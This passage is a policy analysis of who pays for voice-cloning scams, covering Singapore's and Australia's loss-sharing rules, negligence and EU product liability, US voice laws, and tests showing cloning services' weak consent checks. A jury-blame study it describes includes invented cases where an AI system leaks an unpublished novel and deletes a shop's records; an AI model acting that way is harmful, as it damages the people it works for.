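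Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists specific duties for banks and phone companies. When someone activates a new digital security token, the bank must block high-risk activities for 12 hours. It must also send real-time alerts and give customers a switch that freezes their account. If someone is rapidly draining a large account, the bank must block the payment until it gets through to the customer, or hold the payment for 24 hours. The phone companies' duties cover text messages, not calls. If a message displays a sender's name, they may accept it only from an authorised distributor, and they must scan all messages for known malicious links.

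Precise duties make disputes cheaper to settle, since the bank either sent the alert or didn't. They also tie liability to a specified precaution, which helps avoid the problems of splitting a loss. But under the framework, a phone company pays nothing for its own failure if the bank failed too, and no firm has a financial reason to do more than the listed duties require.

The framework covers only unauthorised transactions that arise from phishing, according to *Public consultation on Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2023) by IMDA, the regulator that wrote the framework with Singapore's central bank. The mother made the payment herself, after a phone call, so she would get nothing. Like her, victims made the transfer themselves in 79% of the scam cases in the first half of 2025, according to Gan (2026) in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared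 Responsibility Framework*. Phishing of all kinds accounted for S$13.3 million of the S$385.6 million that scam victims lost in the first half of 2024, or about 3%.

There is little evidence on how well the framework works. Chor's *Fraud, scam claims against S'pore financial firms rise for third year* (2026) reports that Singapore's financial disputes centre handled 1,515 fraud and scam claims in 2025/26, up 18% on the year before. That total isn't limited to claims under the framework, so the rise doesn't show that the framework is failing. CNA's *Man lost S$3,800 in card phishing scam after clicking on TikTok ad* (2026) describes a victim who lost his case against his bank because a tribunal considered him grossly negligent for ignoring its repeated warnings. The framework doesn't cover platforms, so victims like him can't use it against the site that showed them the advertisement.

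Singapore regulates platforms through codes and fines. AsiaOne's *Combatting scams* (2026) describes the codes that the police issued in August. By 31 January 2027, social media companies must check advertisers' identities against government records and refuse advertisements for financial services from anyone without a Singapore licence. WhatsApp, Telegram and five other services must show warnings about suspicious accounts and let users silence or block calls from unknown ones. These rules would apply if the mother's caller had used an app, a case the British act excludes.

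In September, Singapore's parliament raised the maximum fine for platforms from S$1 million to S$10 million, according to *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws* (Sun, 2026). The new maximum is roughly what Meta was earning worldwide in half a day from its most suspicious advertisements. Direct orders may still work. In September 2025 and January 2026, the police ordered Meta to act against impersonation, and they credit the orders with reducing impersonation scams on Facebook. Cases in which criminals posed as government officials fell from 1,772 in the first half of 2025 to 1,363 in the first half of 2026. But this count covers every channel, so orders to one company may not explain the whole fall.

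### Australia's duties for all three sectors

Australia puts banks, phone companies and platforms under a single law, the Scams Prevention Framework Act. The Act took effect in February 2025, but it applies only to businesses that the government designates, and the government did not designate any until May 2026. In the draft designations, the platforms were social media, search engines and instant messaging, according to the Australian Treasury's *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025). According to the *Scams Prevention Framework* page from ASIC, the regulator responsible for the banks, most of the duties start on 31 March 2027, so there are no results yet.

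Companies in all three sectors must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026), a guide by the law firm HSF Kramer, says that detailed codes will set minimum standards for each sector and that companies with larger or riskier operations may have to do more. The maximum penalty is A$50 million per contravention, and victims will be able to sue for damages, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026), another law firm. Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* reports that the regulator has already obtained a penalty of A$35 million from a retail bank for failings in scam prevention, before the new duties start.

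The Australian definition of a scam covers a criminal who poses as a daughter. The mother's loss would be about A$12,000. She could complain to any of the companies involved, and they would have to cooperate on an answer. If that failed, she could go to a free complaints body that will cover all three sectors. Under the government's proposals, companies would automatically refund verified losses below A$3,000, and companies that had broken their duties would normally pay equal shares of larger losses.

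The table compares the two designs for a fraud that both would cover, with a loss above A$3,000.

| Who broke a duty | Who pays in Singapore | Who pays in Australia, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Customer | Customer |
| Bank | Bank | Bank |
| Phone company | Phone company | Phone company |
| Platform | Customer | Platform |
| Bank and phone company | Bank | Half each |
| All three | Bank | A third each |

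An equal split works better here than it would if firms that had met their duties also had to contribute, because a company can avoid its share by complying. But some of the problem remains, because if the bank and the phone company have both broken their duties, a platform saves only A$4,000 of the A$12,000 by meeting its own.

The mother's best chance would be against a bank. The draft code requires banks to identify scam transactions, limit high-risk ones and block accounts linked to scams, and a large first payment to a mule account could trigger all three duties. She would still have to argue over what counts as "reasonable", which is harder than showing that a bank didn't send an alert. Companies must tell complainants whether they complied, but they have an interest in concluding that they did. The platform that hosted an innocent video has probably broken no duty. Under the proposed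 guidelines, the role of businesses outside the designated sectors doesn't count, so a company that sold the cloning tool would pay no share.

### The platforms' objections

Platforms argue that they already remove huge numbers of scams and that criminals adapt. Ofcom agrees that fraudsters quickly find ways round new measures, and accepts that its proposals could be expensive. Checking an advertiser's identity doesn't stop a criminal who has hijacked an honest advertiser's account. A duty to find scams in encrypted chats would require platforms to weaken the encryption or scan messages on users' phones. But the argument that platforms can't do much more is weak for paid advertisements, as Meta's short-lived crackdown on Chinese advertisers shows.

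Deciding what counts as a scam can also be hard. Singapore's police once gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The others included offers of 80% off a designer brand, advertisements for fake concert tickets, and job offers from people posing as big technology companies. Meta conceded in a presentation that these violated the spirit of its policy, so better rules would have caught many of them. But some steep discounts are real, and a reviewer can't always tell which ones are scams before the goods fail to arrive.

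The objection about over-removal is stronger, because large fines, like the EU's recourse claim, give platforms a reason to delete lawful content. Similar mistakes happen in banking. According to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026), Gan told Singapore's parliament that a substantial number of the transfers banks flag turn out to be legitimate, and members worried that new police powers would lock innocent people out of their accounts.

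A business that has to prove its identity before it can advertise loses a little time, and the platform doesn't have to judge whether its claims are true. A duty to find and delete fraudulent posts is a greater risk to legitimate posts, because software can mistake satire for impersonation, or a victim's warning that quotes a scam for the scam itself.

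## Can the developer of a cloning tool be made to pay?

Neither Australia's scheme nor the refund rules in Britain, the EU and the US cover the company that sold the cloning tool. To recover the £6,000 from that company, the mother would have to rely on general law, most obviously negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. English and American courts apply similar tests. She would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, that such a loss was foreseeable, and that the law compensates losses of this kind.

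### Where a negligence claim breaks down

Foreseeability is the easiest part. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, warned in March 2023 that scammers were using AI in fake family emergencies, so a company that sells cloning can hardly call such a fraud unforeseeable. The mother also doesn't have to show that the developer could have predicted the exact trick. Lui and Miglionico, two British legal scholars, point out in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams* that a foreseeable risk of harm can be enough.

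Whether the developer breached a duty depends on what it did. A developer looks careless if its service clones any uploaded recording without asking whose voice it is. Making the speaker read out a fresh sentence looks careful, even if a determined criminal gets past the check. Lui and Miglionico think developers should have to verify consent before they process an identifiable person's voice.

Causation is much harder to prove, because the mother doesn't know which tool the criminal used. Richards and colleagues found that neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of cases in the AI Incident Database. In one of these, a caller cloned the voice of a Canadian couple's son, posed as his lawyer and asked for legal fees.

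Even if the police find the software on the criminal's laptop, its developer can argue that the criminal would have committed the same fraud with another tool. Courts normally ask whether the loss would have happened without the developer's breach. Free cloning software is so easy to get that the loss may well have happened anyway.

American courts have occasionally let people sue without identifying which manufacturer made the product that harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy to sue several makers, each of which would pay according to its share of the market. Those companies had all sold the same drug, but cloning tools differ. A similar rule would make a company that checks consent pay for frauds that criminals commit with tools that don't check it. Nobody could work out a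 market share for software that people copy free of charge, either.

Another obstacle is that courts usually treat a deliberate crime as the criminal's responsibility, unless the defendant had, for example, some control over the criminal or had undertaken to protect the victim. Lui and Miglionico cite bank cases that show how strictly English judges apply this rule. In *Santander v CCP Graduate School* (2025), the High Court accepted that a bank can foresee harm to strangers once it learns that fraudsters have used one of its accounts, but ruled that the bank's relationship with those strangers wasn't close enough to create a duty of care.

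If a bank that held the mule account is not liable to the victim in negligence, a software company that never handled the money probably isn't either. The mother's lawyer could answer that the bank only received the money, while the developer supplied the voice that deceived her. That distinction is fair, but a court would have to make new law to act on it.

Her last problem is that the £6,000 is pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. Courts in England and most American states rarely award damages for it in negligence unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the claimant, as an accountant does for a client. Judges worry that one careless act could otherwise expose a company to claims from an unlimited number of people. The mother is one person who lost a known sum, so that worry is weak here, but the rule still applies.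 If the call had left her with a diagnosed psychiatric illness, she might have a claim for the illness, but not for the £6,000, because the illness didn't cause that loss.

Courts do compensate people who lose money through fraud, as opposed to carelessness. In many American states, someone who knowingly gives a fraudster substantial help shares his liability. English judges require more, roughly that the two acted together. The mother's best claim would therefore be against a service that learned a customer was running scams and kept his account open. Few victims could prove that, and the maker of free software usually has no customer accounts to close.

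### Product liability and lost money

Someone who claims for a defective product has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that the maker was careless. In Great Britain the Consumer Protection Act 1987 governs these claims, and it covers injuries and damage to private property, not money lost to a scam. According to Lui and Miglionico, the act doesn't currently cover apps and AI systems. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the act. But extending it to software wouldn't help the mother unless Parliament also widened the kinds of loss it covers.

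The EU has extended product liability to software without widening the losses it covers that far. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product whether people run it on a laptop or use it online. According to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a recent correction brought forward by one day. Older products generally stay under the 1985 rules.

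Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. When Reed Smith counted in late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, and five had shown no public sign of progress. Germany's new rules take effect on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had not sent parliament a bill five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Where a country is late, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to hope that judges can interpret the old national law in line with it.

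Northern Ireland, which still follows some EU rules on goods, has the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. People there may therefore soon have different rights from people in England.

Neither of them would get the £6,000 back from the developer, though. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. One of its recitals states that pure economic loss does not by itself create liability. *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade publication ActuIA, likewise concludes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand must pay for harm to people but not for lost money. Lui and Miglionico write that producers of deepfake software can be accountable under the directive for "any victims' losses", but its text doesn't support that.

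The directive could still help someone made ill by the call. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The criminal's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim. But the claimant would have to identify the tool and persuade a court that it was defective, even though it worked as its maker intended. She might argue that the public is entitled to expect a cloning service to check whose voice it is copying. That argument would fail against a volunteer's free program, because the directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

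A victim in the EU has to rely on national fault-based law to recover purely financial loss, and that law varies by country. French law has no general bar on compensating such losses. German law mostly excludes them in negligence claims, but makes an exception when the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the claimant.

### A withdrawn proposal and a duty to mark

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. Judges could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to a harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have done little for the mother, because she would still have had to identify the developer, and national law would still have decided whether her kind of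 loss could be compensated.

Some politicians want to try again. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed one of them, the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei, about the gaps that the withdrawal left. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Commission president's centrist allies disagree about new liability rules, and quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison fits AI that malfunctions, but a cloning tool works as it should when a criminal uses it, so a law based on that comparison would not cover it.

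The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates cloning tools more directly. Under Article 50, companies that provide tools for generating sound, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect. This duty covers open-source tools as well as commercial ones. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, but fraudsters won't comply. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although an amendment gave providers of tools already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output.

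The mother can't hear such a mark, so it would help her only if her phone or its network checked for it. Regulators can fine a company that leaves the marks out, but the act gives victims no right to compensation. In Germany, a victim could argue that the marking duty is a law meant to protect people like her. If a court agreed, the bar on claims for financial loss would not apply, but she would still have to show that a mark would have stopped the fraud.

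### American laws on cloned voices

American lawmakers and courts have dealt with cloning tools more specifically, but mostly for the benefit of the person whose voice someone copies.

| Measure | Status | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| *Lehrman v. Lovo* | A federal judge let some claims continue in July 2025 | Person impersonated |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Person impersonated |
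| NO FAKES bill | Reintroduced in Congress in April 2025; lapses in early January 2027 unless it passes | Person impersonated |
| FTC proposal on supplying the means of impersonation | Proposed in February 2024; still not a rule | Person deceived, through the FTC |

Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded scripts for clients they met on the freelance site Fiverr. They allege that the clients worked for Lovo, which sells AI voices, and promised to use the recordings only for limited purposes such as research, but that Lovo then sold clones of their voices. Judge Oetken, who also ruled in the Citibank case, dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, partly because copyright protects a recording but not the sound of someone's voice. He let them continue with claims for breach of contract and under New York's laws on deceptive practices and the commercial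 use of a person's voice.

The two actors knew whom to sue because Lovo was openly selling the voices. The daughter in the running example has no such way to find out whom to sue, and she has no contract with anyone.

Tennessee's law protects the voice as property and also lets a person sue whoever makes available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce that person's voice or likeness without authorisation. The NO FAKES bill, which would create a similar right nationwide, contains a comparable test for products and services. A website that offered clones of one named singer would probably be covered by both. The provider of a general cloning service can argue that its primary purpose is to help people make audiobooks or dub films, so neither measure is likely to cover the kind of tool a criminal would use on a young woman who is not famous.

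The FTC's proposal is the only one of the four that focuses on the person deceived. The agency already bans impersonation of businesses and government bodies. It proposed extending the ban to impersonation of individuals and to anyone who supplies goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone will use them for unlawful impersonation. The FTC could seek penalties and consumer refunds from a company that broke such a rule, but the mother couldn't sue under it herself. How many sellers the rule covered would depend largely on what "reason to know" means. Every seller of voice cloning has reason to know that some customer will misuse it, so the rule would cover the whole industry if that is enough, but very few sellers if they must have reason to suspect a particular customer.

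Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what others post, may or may not protect a company whose AI produces the content. Lui and Miglionico say it doesn't, citing law professor Eric Goldman's commentary on a 2026 case about AI improvements to advertisements on Meta's platforms. The claimants in that case still lost, and the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question. A cloning service could also argue that the user types the words and the tool supplies only the voice. The mother would answer that the voice is what deceived her. She could also base her claim on the missing consent check rather than on anything the voice said. In Germany, however, a Munich court treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own content, according to Lui and Miglionico.

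State laws such as Tennessee's also face federal opposition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. The order can't repeal a state statute, so Tennessee's ELVIS Act stands unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. Federal pre-emption would mainly threaten the claims of people whose voices are copied, since they rely on statutes like this one. The mother relies on older, general rules against fraud and negligence, which a federal law aimed at AI rules might well leave in place.

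### Whom would jurors blame?

If a claim against a developer reached an American jury, the jurors would usually have to divide the fault between the parties. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people might do this by giving each of 199 Americans two of four invented cases. One case involved a faked kidnapping. In the others, a man with kidney disease followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, an AI system leaked an unpublished novel, and another AI system deleted a shop's records. The victim lost $100,000 in each case.

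In the kidnapping case, a fan of a TikTok influencer uses her videos to make fake recordings of her crying that she has been kidnapped. He makes one with an AI tool and the others with older, non-AI software, then shares them on a forum. A scammer downloads them and plays one to her husband, who sends the money without ringing her. The police never find the scammer and can't tell which recording he used. The couple sue the fan, as the user of the AI tool, and the company that developed and deployed it.

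Participants answered in three phases. They first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system itself. They then learned that the law doesn't treat an AI system as a person that can be at fault, and divided the fault among the other three. Finally, they learned the rules that convert shares of fault into payments, and divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

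The researchers wrote the kidnapping case so that nothing proved the company had contributed to the harm. They intended the facts to imply 20% of the fault for the couple, 80% for the fan and none for the company, and the averages in the second phase were close to that. In one group of 52 participants, 44 assigned the company no fault. People therefore seem willing to clear a developer when nobody can show that its tool made the recording, and the mother can't show that either.

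The couple's average share doesn't show how much participants disagreed. In the other group that judged this case, only seven of 44 participants put the couple's fault between 1% and 20%. The other 37 assigned them either no fault or more than 20%. The instructions had told everyone that the wife's videos enabled the cloning and that the husband's failure to check made the scam succeed. If a court found the couple 20% at fault, their compensation would fall to $80,000 in most states. They would get nothing in the few states, such as Maryland, that bar any claimant who is partly at fault.

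Across the four cases, 36% of participants who passed the attention checks blamed the AI system itself at least once. They blamed it much less often in the kidnapping case (16% of answers) than when it had leaked the novel (40%) or deleted the records (37%). This makes sense, because in the novel and records cases the system did something its user hadn't wanted.

When participants could no longer blame the AI, 73% of the answers that had blamed it shifted less than the AI's full share of the blame to the company. Some of that share went to the victim or the user instead. For example, if a participant had first assigned 40% of the blame to the company and 15% to the AI, shifting the AI's full share to the company would have brought the company to 55%.

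But this figure includes people who only scaled up the other shares in proportion, to 12%, 47% and 41% in the example. Once the researchers allowed for that, the victim or the user still gained extra blame in 27% of the answers, as when one participant changed the split to 25%, 30% and 45%. The 27% is better evidence that people moved blame away from the company, because using the 73% means assuming that the company should have absorbed all of the AI's share. Some of the change could also come from people answering inconsistently, since no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list.

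Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Under this rule, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault, which matters when the other defendants have no money. Jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid, but the results of the third phase are somewhat reassuring. Participants who learned about a rule with a sharp threshold crossed it in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only rules without one. The proposal wouldn't help the couple if a jury assigned the company no fault. It also covers only harm from unintentional acts, so it wouldn't apply to a criminal who cloned the voice himself.

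The experiment also differs from a real trial. The participants all had a university degree, read a one-paragraph summary and decided alone, whereas jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. Participants couldn't assign any fault to the scammer, though juries in many American states can. Allowing this would probably have reduced everyone else's share. The case also combines the impersonated wife and the deceived husband into a single victim, so the results can't show whether people blame someone more for posting videos or for failing to call back.

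### The case for shared liability

Lui and Miglionico propose changing the law so that the person who makes a deepfake, the developer of the software and the platform that spreads it each bear losses in proportion to their contribution. Developers would need a licence before releasing their software and would be negligent if they lacked adequate risk management and verification. Lui and Miglionico argue that this would compensate victims and deter everyone involved, including companies that now lose nothing when a criminal uses their product.

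They focus mainly on fraudulent investment advertising on social media and do not analyse WhatsApp or similar services. They also admit that their scheme has serious difficulties: courts may struggle to measure each party's contribution, victims bear a heavy burden of proof, and the deepfake's maker is often anonymous and abroad.

Proportionate liability leaves the victim short when the criminal can't be found. Suppose a court assigns 80% of the responsibility for the mother's £6,000 loss to the criminal and 10% each to the developer and a platform. If nobody finds the criminal, she gets £1,200. Joint and several liability would let her collect the full sum from either company, but a company with a tenth of the responsibility could then have to pay all of it. Lui and Miglionico mention that the Product Liability Directive uses joint and several liability, but they don't explain how it would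 fit with their own proportionate scheme.

They also hold up Singapore as a possible model for Britain, although its framework for sharing losses doesn't cover developers.

The most common objection to making developers pay is that voice cloning has many good uses, such as giving a voice back to people who have lost theirs through illness. British judges faced this problem in 1988, when the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, refused to hold the electronics company Amstrad responsible for selling a twin-deck cassette recorder that many buyers used to copy music illegally. The machine had lawful uses, and Amstrad couldn't control how people used it after they bought it.

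A cloning program on a criminal's own computer is much like that recorder. An online cloning service is different because it receives every recording and can refuse one. Lui and Miglionico accept that legitimate uses make blanket liability hard to justify, so they propose making developers liable for leaving out safeguards, not for selling the tool. That is reasonable for online services, but they go too far in writing that failing to use digital forensic techniques amounts to gross negligence. A developer would then be grossly negligent even if the technique would not have prevented the fraud.

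The article also mixes two kinds of harm. Early on, it assigns faulty AI output to negligence and product liability, and treats deliberate misuse as mainly the responsibility of the person who intends the fraud. Later it uses negligence and product liability to make developers pay for deliberate misuse. A legislature could decide to do that, but it would need a reason other than a defect in the product. The best reason is probably that the developer profits from a service it could make harder to abuse.

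Open models are a stronger objection, which a licensing scheme doesn't answer, because criminals can still switch to free software that nobody can recall. Free software takes a little effort to set up, so some careless criminals may stay with commercial services, and a duty on those services could prevent some frauds, though not most. Richards and colleagues found that cases with no identifiable developer or deployer seem to create the strongest public demand for a response and new legislation, but a right to sue the developer is least useful in those cases.

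A recourse claim by the bank might work better than a lawsuit by the mother. The bank has already refunded her under the British rule and knows about many similar frauds, so it is more likely than she is to notice that several of them involved the same cloning service. It can also afford lawyers. But Parliament would have to create the claim, because the bank's loss, like hers, is purely financial, so an ordinary negligence suit would fail for the same reason.

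## Do liability rules change what AI developers build?

Refund rules put the cost of fraud on payment firms. They give a company whose software cloned a voice for the fraud no reason to change its product, unless somebody passes the cost on to it. Courts, regulators, business partners, insurers and the public could also put pressure on the company.

| Source of pressure | Does it affect voice-cloning companies today? |
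|---|---|
| Lawsuits by victims | Very little, because victims rarely know which tool the criminal used and the law seldom compensates lost money |
| Claims by banks or platforms | No: British banks can recover only from the receiving bank, and the EU's new claims cover only payment firms and hosting services |
| Regulators | Somewhat, mainly through the EU's duty to mark AI output |
| Contracts | Yes, but the terms mostly protect the developer |
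| Insurance | Hardly at all |
| Reputation | Yes, mainly after scandals about famous people |

American regulators have mostly punished the people who use cloned voices. The FCC fined a political consultant $6 million for the fake Biden calls of January 2024, but it did not fine ElevenLabs, a leading voice-cloning service. The consultant and a magician had used ElevenLabs to make the voice, according to US Senate testimony from the non-profit Consumer Reports (Brookman, 2025, *Statement of Justin Brookman*).

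In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Rytr, the maker of software that could write unlimited fake customer reviews with invented details, but it cancelled its order in December 2025. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, called the reversal "a green light for scammers". The reversal also weakens the legal threat to cloning companies, because the case against Rytr rested on the idea that a company can break the law by supplying the means of deception.

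Contracts usually shift the cost of misuse away from the developer. A cloning service's terms typically require customers to cover its losses if they misuse the tool. A publisher can do that, but a criminal who signed up under a false name won't. The developer's own suppliers have more influence. In May 2025 Civitai, a site that hosts image-generating models, banned models of real people under pressure from its card payment processors, and it also cited new laws. That dispute was largely about sexual images. Payment firms could press cloning services in the same way over scams, but there is no sign that refund costs have led them to do so.

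An insurer can require safeguards, as fire insurers require sprinklers, but only if it expects claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A company with assets at stake has more reason to be careful if it loses cover.

### What a scam costs the developer

Suppose a court would hold a developer responsible for 30% of a £5,000 scam, but victims can trace the tool in only 2% of cases. The developer's expected liability for each scam is

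£5,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 = £30

These percentages are invented, and £30 is probably too high, because it would require every traced victim to win in court. If only one in ten won, the figure would be £3.

Deepfakes are rarely traced to the tool that made them. Sharma and colleagues found that most of their 569 incidents involved "unknown deepfake technology". The AI Incident Database's *Voice cloning technology developers* includes a case very like the running example. In May 2026 Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian mother, wired $5,400 to Mexico during a five-hour call in which she heard what she believed was her kidnapped daughter's voice. The entry lists the tool's developer only as "voice cloning technology developers". By contrast, the security company Pindrop identified ElevenLabs' software within days of the Biden calls, but it had recordings to analyse, which few families have.

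Suppose criminals use one service for 1,000 of these scams a year. A consent check would stop half of them on that service and cost £100,000 a year, including lost customers.

| Rule | Yearly saving to the developer from the check | Is the check worth it to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of scams traced, developer pays 30% | £15,000 | No |
| 2% traced, developer pays the whole loss | £50,000 | No |
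| 50% traced, developer pays 30% | £375,000 | Yes |
| 2% traced, developer pays 30%, plus a £250,000 fine for having no working check and a 50% yearly chance of inspection | £140,000 | Yes |

The check would save victims £2.5 million a year if the criminals it stopped gave up. If nine in ten switched to another tool, it would still save £250,000, well over its cost. Yet under the first rule, the developer would lose £85,000 a year by installing it. At a 30% share, victims would have to trace more than 13% of scams before the developer broke even.

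Traceable output would therefore help, but a developer has a financial reason not to provide it, because raising the tracing rate from 2% to 50% increases its expected liability from £30 to £750 per scam. A legislature that relied on lawsuits would also have to require traceable output or charge more to companies whose output nobody can trace.

A fixed penalty avoids this problem because an inspector can open an account and try to clone a colleague's voice, without having to find a victim or identify the tool used in a particular crime. Sharma and colleagues propose a similar scheme in which cloning services would pay money into escrow and get it back only if they passed audits of their watermarks, complaint handling and public reporting. Because the money is due in advance, a company that later went bankrupt would already have paid. They would also have providers pay a share of their revenue,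 or a fee for each use, into a fund for victims' support and shared tracing systems. A fee for each use would work like Shavell's tax on risky activity.

### What happened when people tested the tools

Consumer Reports ran much the same test as such an inspector would. For a study published in March 2025, it chose six free or cheap voice-cloning products with a range of safeguards and tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. It succeeded easily with four of them.

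| Product | What it required as proof of consent | What it required to open an account |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box or similar statement | More than a name and email address |
| Speechify | A ticked box or similar statement | Name, email address or both |
| PlayHT | A ticked box or similar statement | Name, email address or both |
| Lovo | A ticked box or similar statement | Name, email address or both |
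| Descript | A specific spoken phrase | Name, email address or both |
| Resemble AI | A specific spoken phrase | More than a name and email address |

The spoken phrase isn't reliable either. Consumer Reports thought users could easily bypass Descript's version, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). A criminal could clone the daughter's voice with a laxer tool and have the clone read the phrase. Consumer Reports tested only six products, which it picked for their variety, so "four out of six" is not an estimate for the whole industry. But the news site Proof examined eight popular services in 2024 and likewise found that most made little or no attempt to check consent.

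UCLA law students later tested one of the four weaker products, Speechify, in more detail for Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). They opened free and paid accounts and cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure. Sign-up required only an email address. Speechify now showed users a script to read aloud, but it didn't check what they said, and they could upload an old recording instead before ticking a box. The students used cloned and ready-made voices to read well-known scam scripts, including one in which a sobbing grandchild asks for $5,000 bail by Zelle or wire transfer. They also used a clone of President Biden's voice to repeat the message from the New Hampshire calls.

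The students wrote the document as a complaint asking regulators to act, so they had a strong reason to look for failures. Still, anyone with an account could repeat the tests. The cheapest plan with cloning cost $19 a month, billed annually at about $228, which is a small expense for a criminal who hopes to make thousands from each victim.

Speechify's script prompt suggests how a company might respond to a badly written penalty. If the law requires "a consent procedure", a company can add a prompt that accepts anything. The law should instead require the consent check to reject a set proportion of attempts to clone someone without consent.

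Some developers describe gaps in their own safeguards. *Alania-2* (2026), the technical report for a Turkish speech system of the same name, describes two kinds of voice clone. For a professional clone, the speaker must read a text live, and software compares the live voice with the recordings. For an instant clone, the user only has to state that the speaker consents. A criminal will choose the instant clone, so the stricter check does little to prevent fraud.

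Consumer Reports wants voice-cloning services to collect credit card details, so that investigators can link a recording to an account, and to block phrases common in scams. But criminals can use stolen cards and reword their scripts. Phrases are even harder to block in tools that change a person's voice as they speak, because the criminal never types a script. Account bans are also weak where a banned user can return with just a new email address.

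In letters published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED how many fraudsters they had banned, how they kept those fraudsters from returning and when they told the police. She also asked ElevenLabs how often its system for blocking famous voices succeeded. A law could require companies to publish these figures every year, which would show more than a list of safeguards.

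### Why companies added safeguards

ElevenLabs is the clearest example of a developer adding safeguards after scandals. In January 2023, users of the message board 4chan cloned celebrities' voices to spread racist and violent material, which prompted the company to consider more safeguards, according to the OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Tool Misused for Deepfake Hate Speech and Fraud* (2023). It then limited cloning to paying customers. The Biden calls followed a year later. By May 2024, ElevenLabs was the only tool in one test that blocked clones of American and British politicians, according to Value the Markets' *Tests find AI tools readily create election lies*, a reprint of an Associated Press story. It still allowed clones of leading EU politicians. ElevenLabs now says it blocks clones of hundreds of public figures, screens customers and uses a spoken check called a "voice CAPTCHA", according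 to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it’s me*.

The new block protects famous people, like those involved in the scandals. The voice of the daughter in the running example would not have been on any list of blocked voices. In the Consumer Reports test a year after the Biden calls, ElevenLabs still let a user clone an ordinary employee's voice by ticking a box.

Publicity doesn't change how every company behaves. Speechify and PlayHT produced believable fakes in all 40 of their runs in the 2024 test. Speechify then did badly in the Consumer Reports study and received Hassan's letter in April 2026, and three months later its consent prompt didn't work. ElevenLabs may have responded more because it sells to large businesses that care about a supplier's reputation, but that is a guess.

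A similar pattern appeared in video. When OpenAI launched its Sora app in September 2025, living people were supposed to appear in videos only if they had recorded a short clip and given permission. Users still made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston. He complained through his union, and OpenAI strengthened the controls in October without a court ordering it to. Unlike Cranston, the daughter is not famous and has no union to complain on her behalf.

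Commercial interest can explain the better consent checks. Descript sells editing software to podcasters, who mostly want to clone their own voices and can read out a consent phrase in little time. Resemble AI also sells deepfake detection, so lax checks on its own cloning would embarrass it. A service that promises a clone of anyone in seconds would lose part of what it sells by adding the same check.

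Lawsuits and voice laws have had less visible effect. Voice actors sued Lovo in May 2024, and Tennessee's voice law took effect that July, but Lovo still required only a self-declaration at the time of the March 2025 study. This is weak evidence that liability in general has little effect, because the actors were suing over voices that Lovo itself sold. A consent check on customers' uploads would not have addressed their complaint.

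The UK's refund rule had been in force for five months when that study came out, and four of the six products still had no real consent check. No evidence shows that a refund rule, in Britain or elsewhere, has changed a cloning developer's product. Five months is a short time, and nobody has compared the same products before and after the rule while allowing for other causes. But there is no good reason to expect a change, because these companies sell worldwide and pay none of the refunds.

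The EU's marking duty would allow a better test because it applies directly to toolmakers and has a clear start date, but it is too recent to have produced results.

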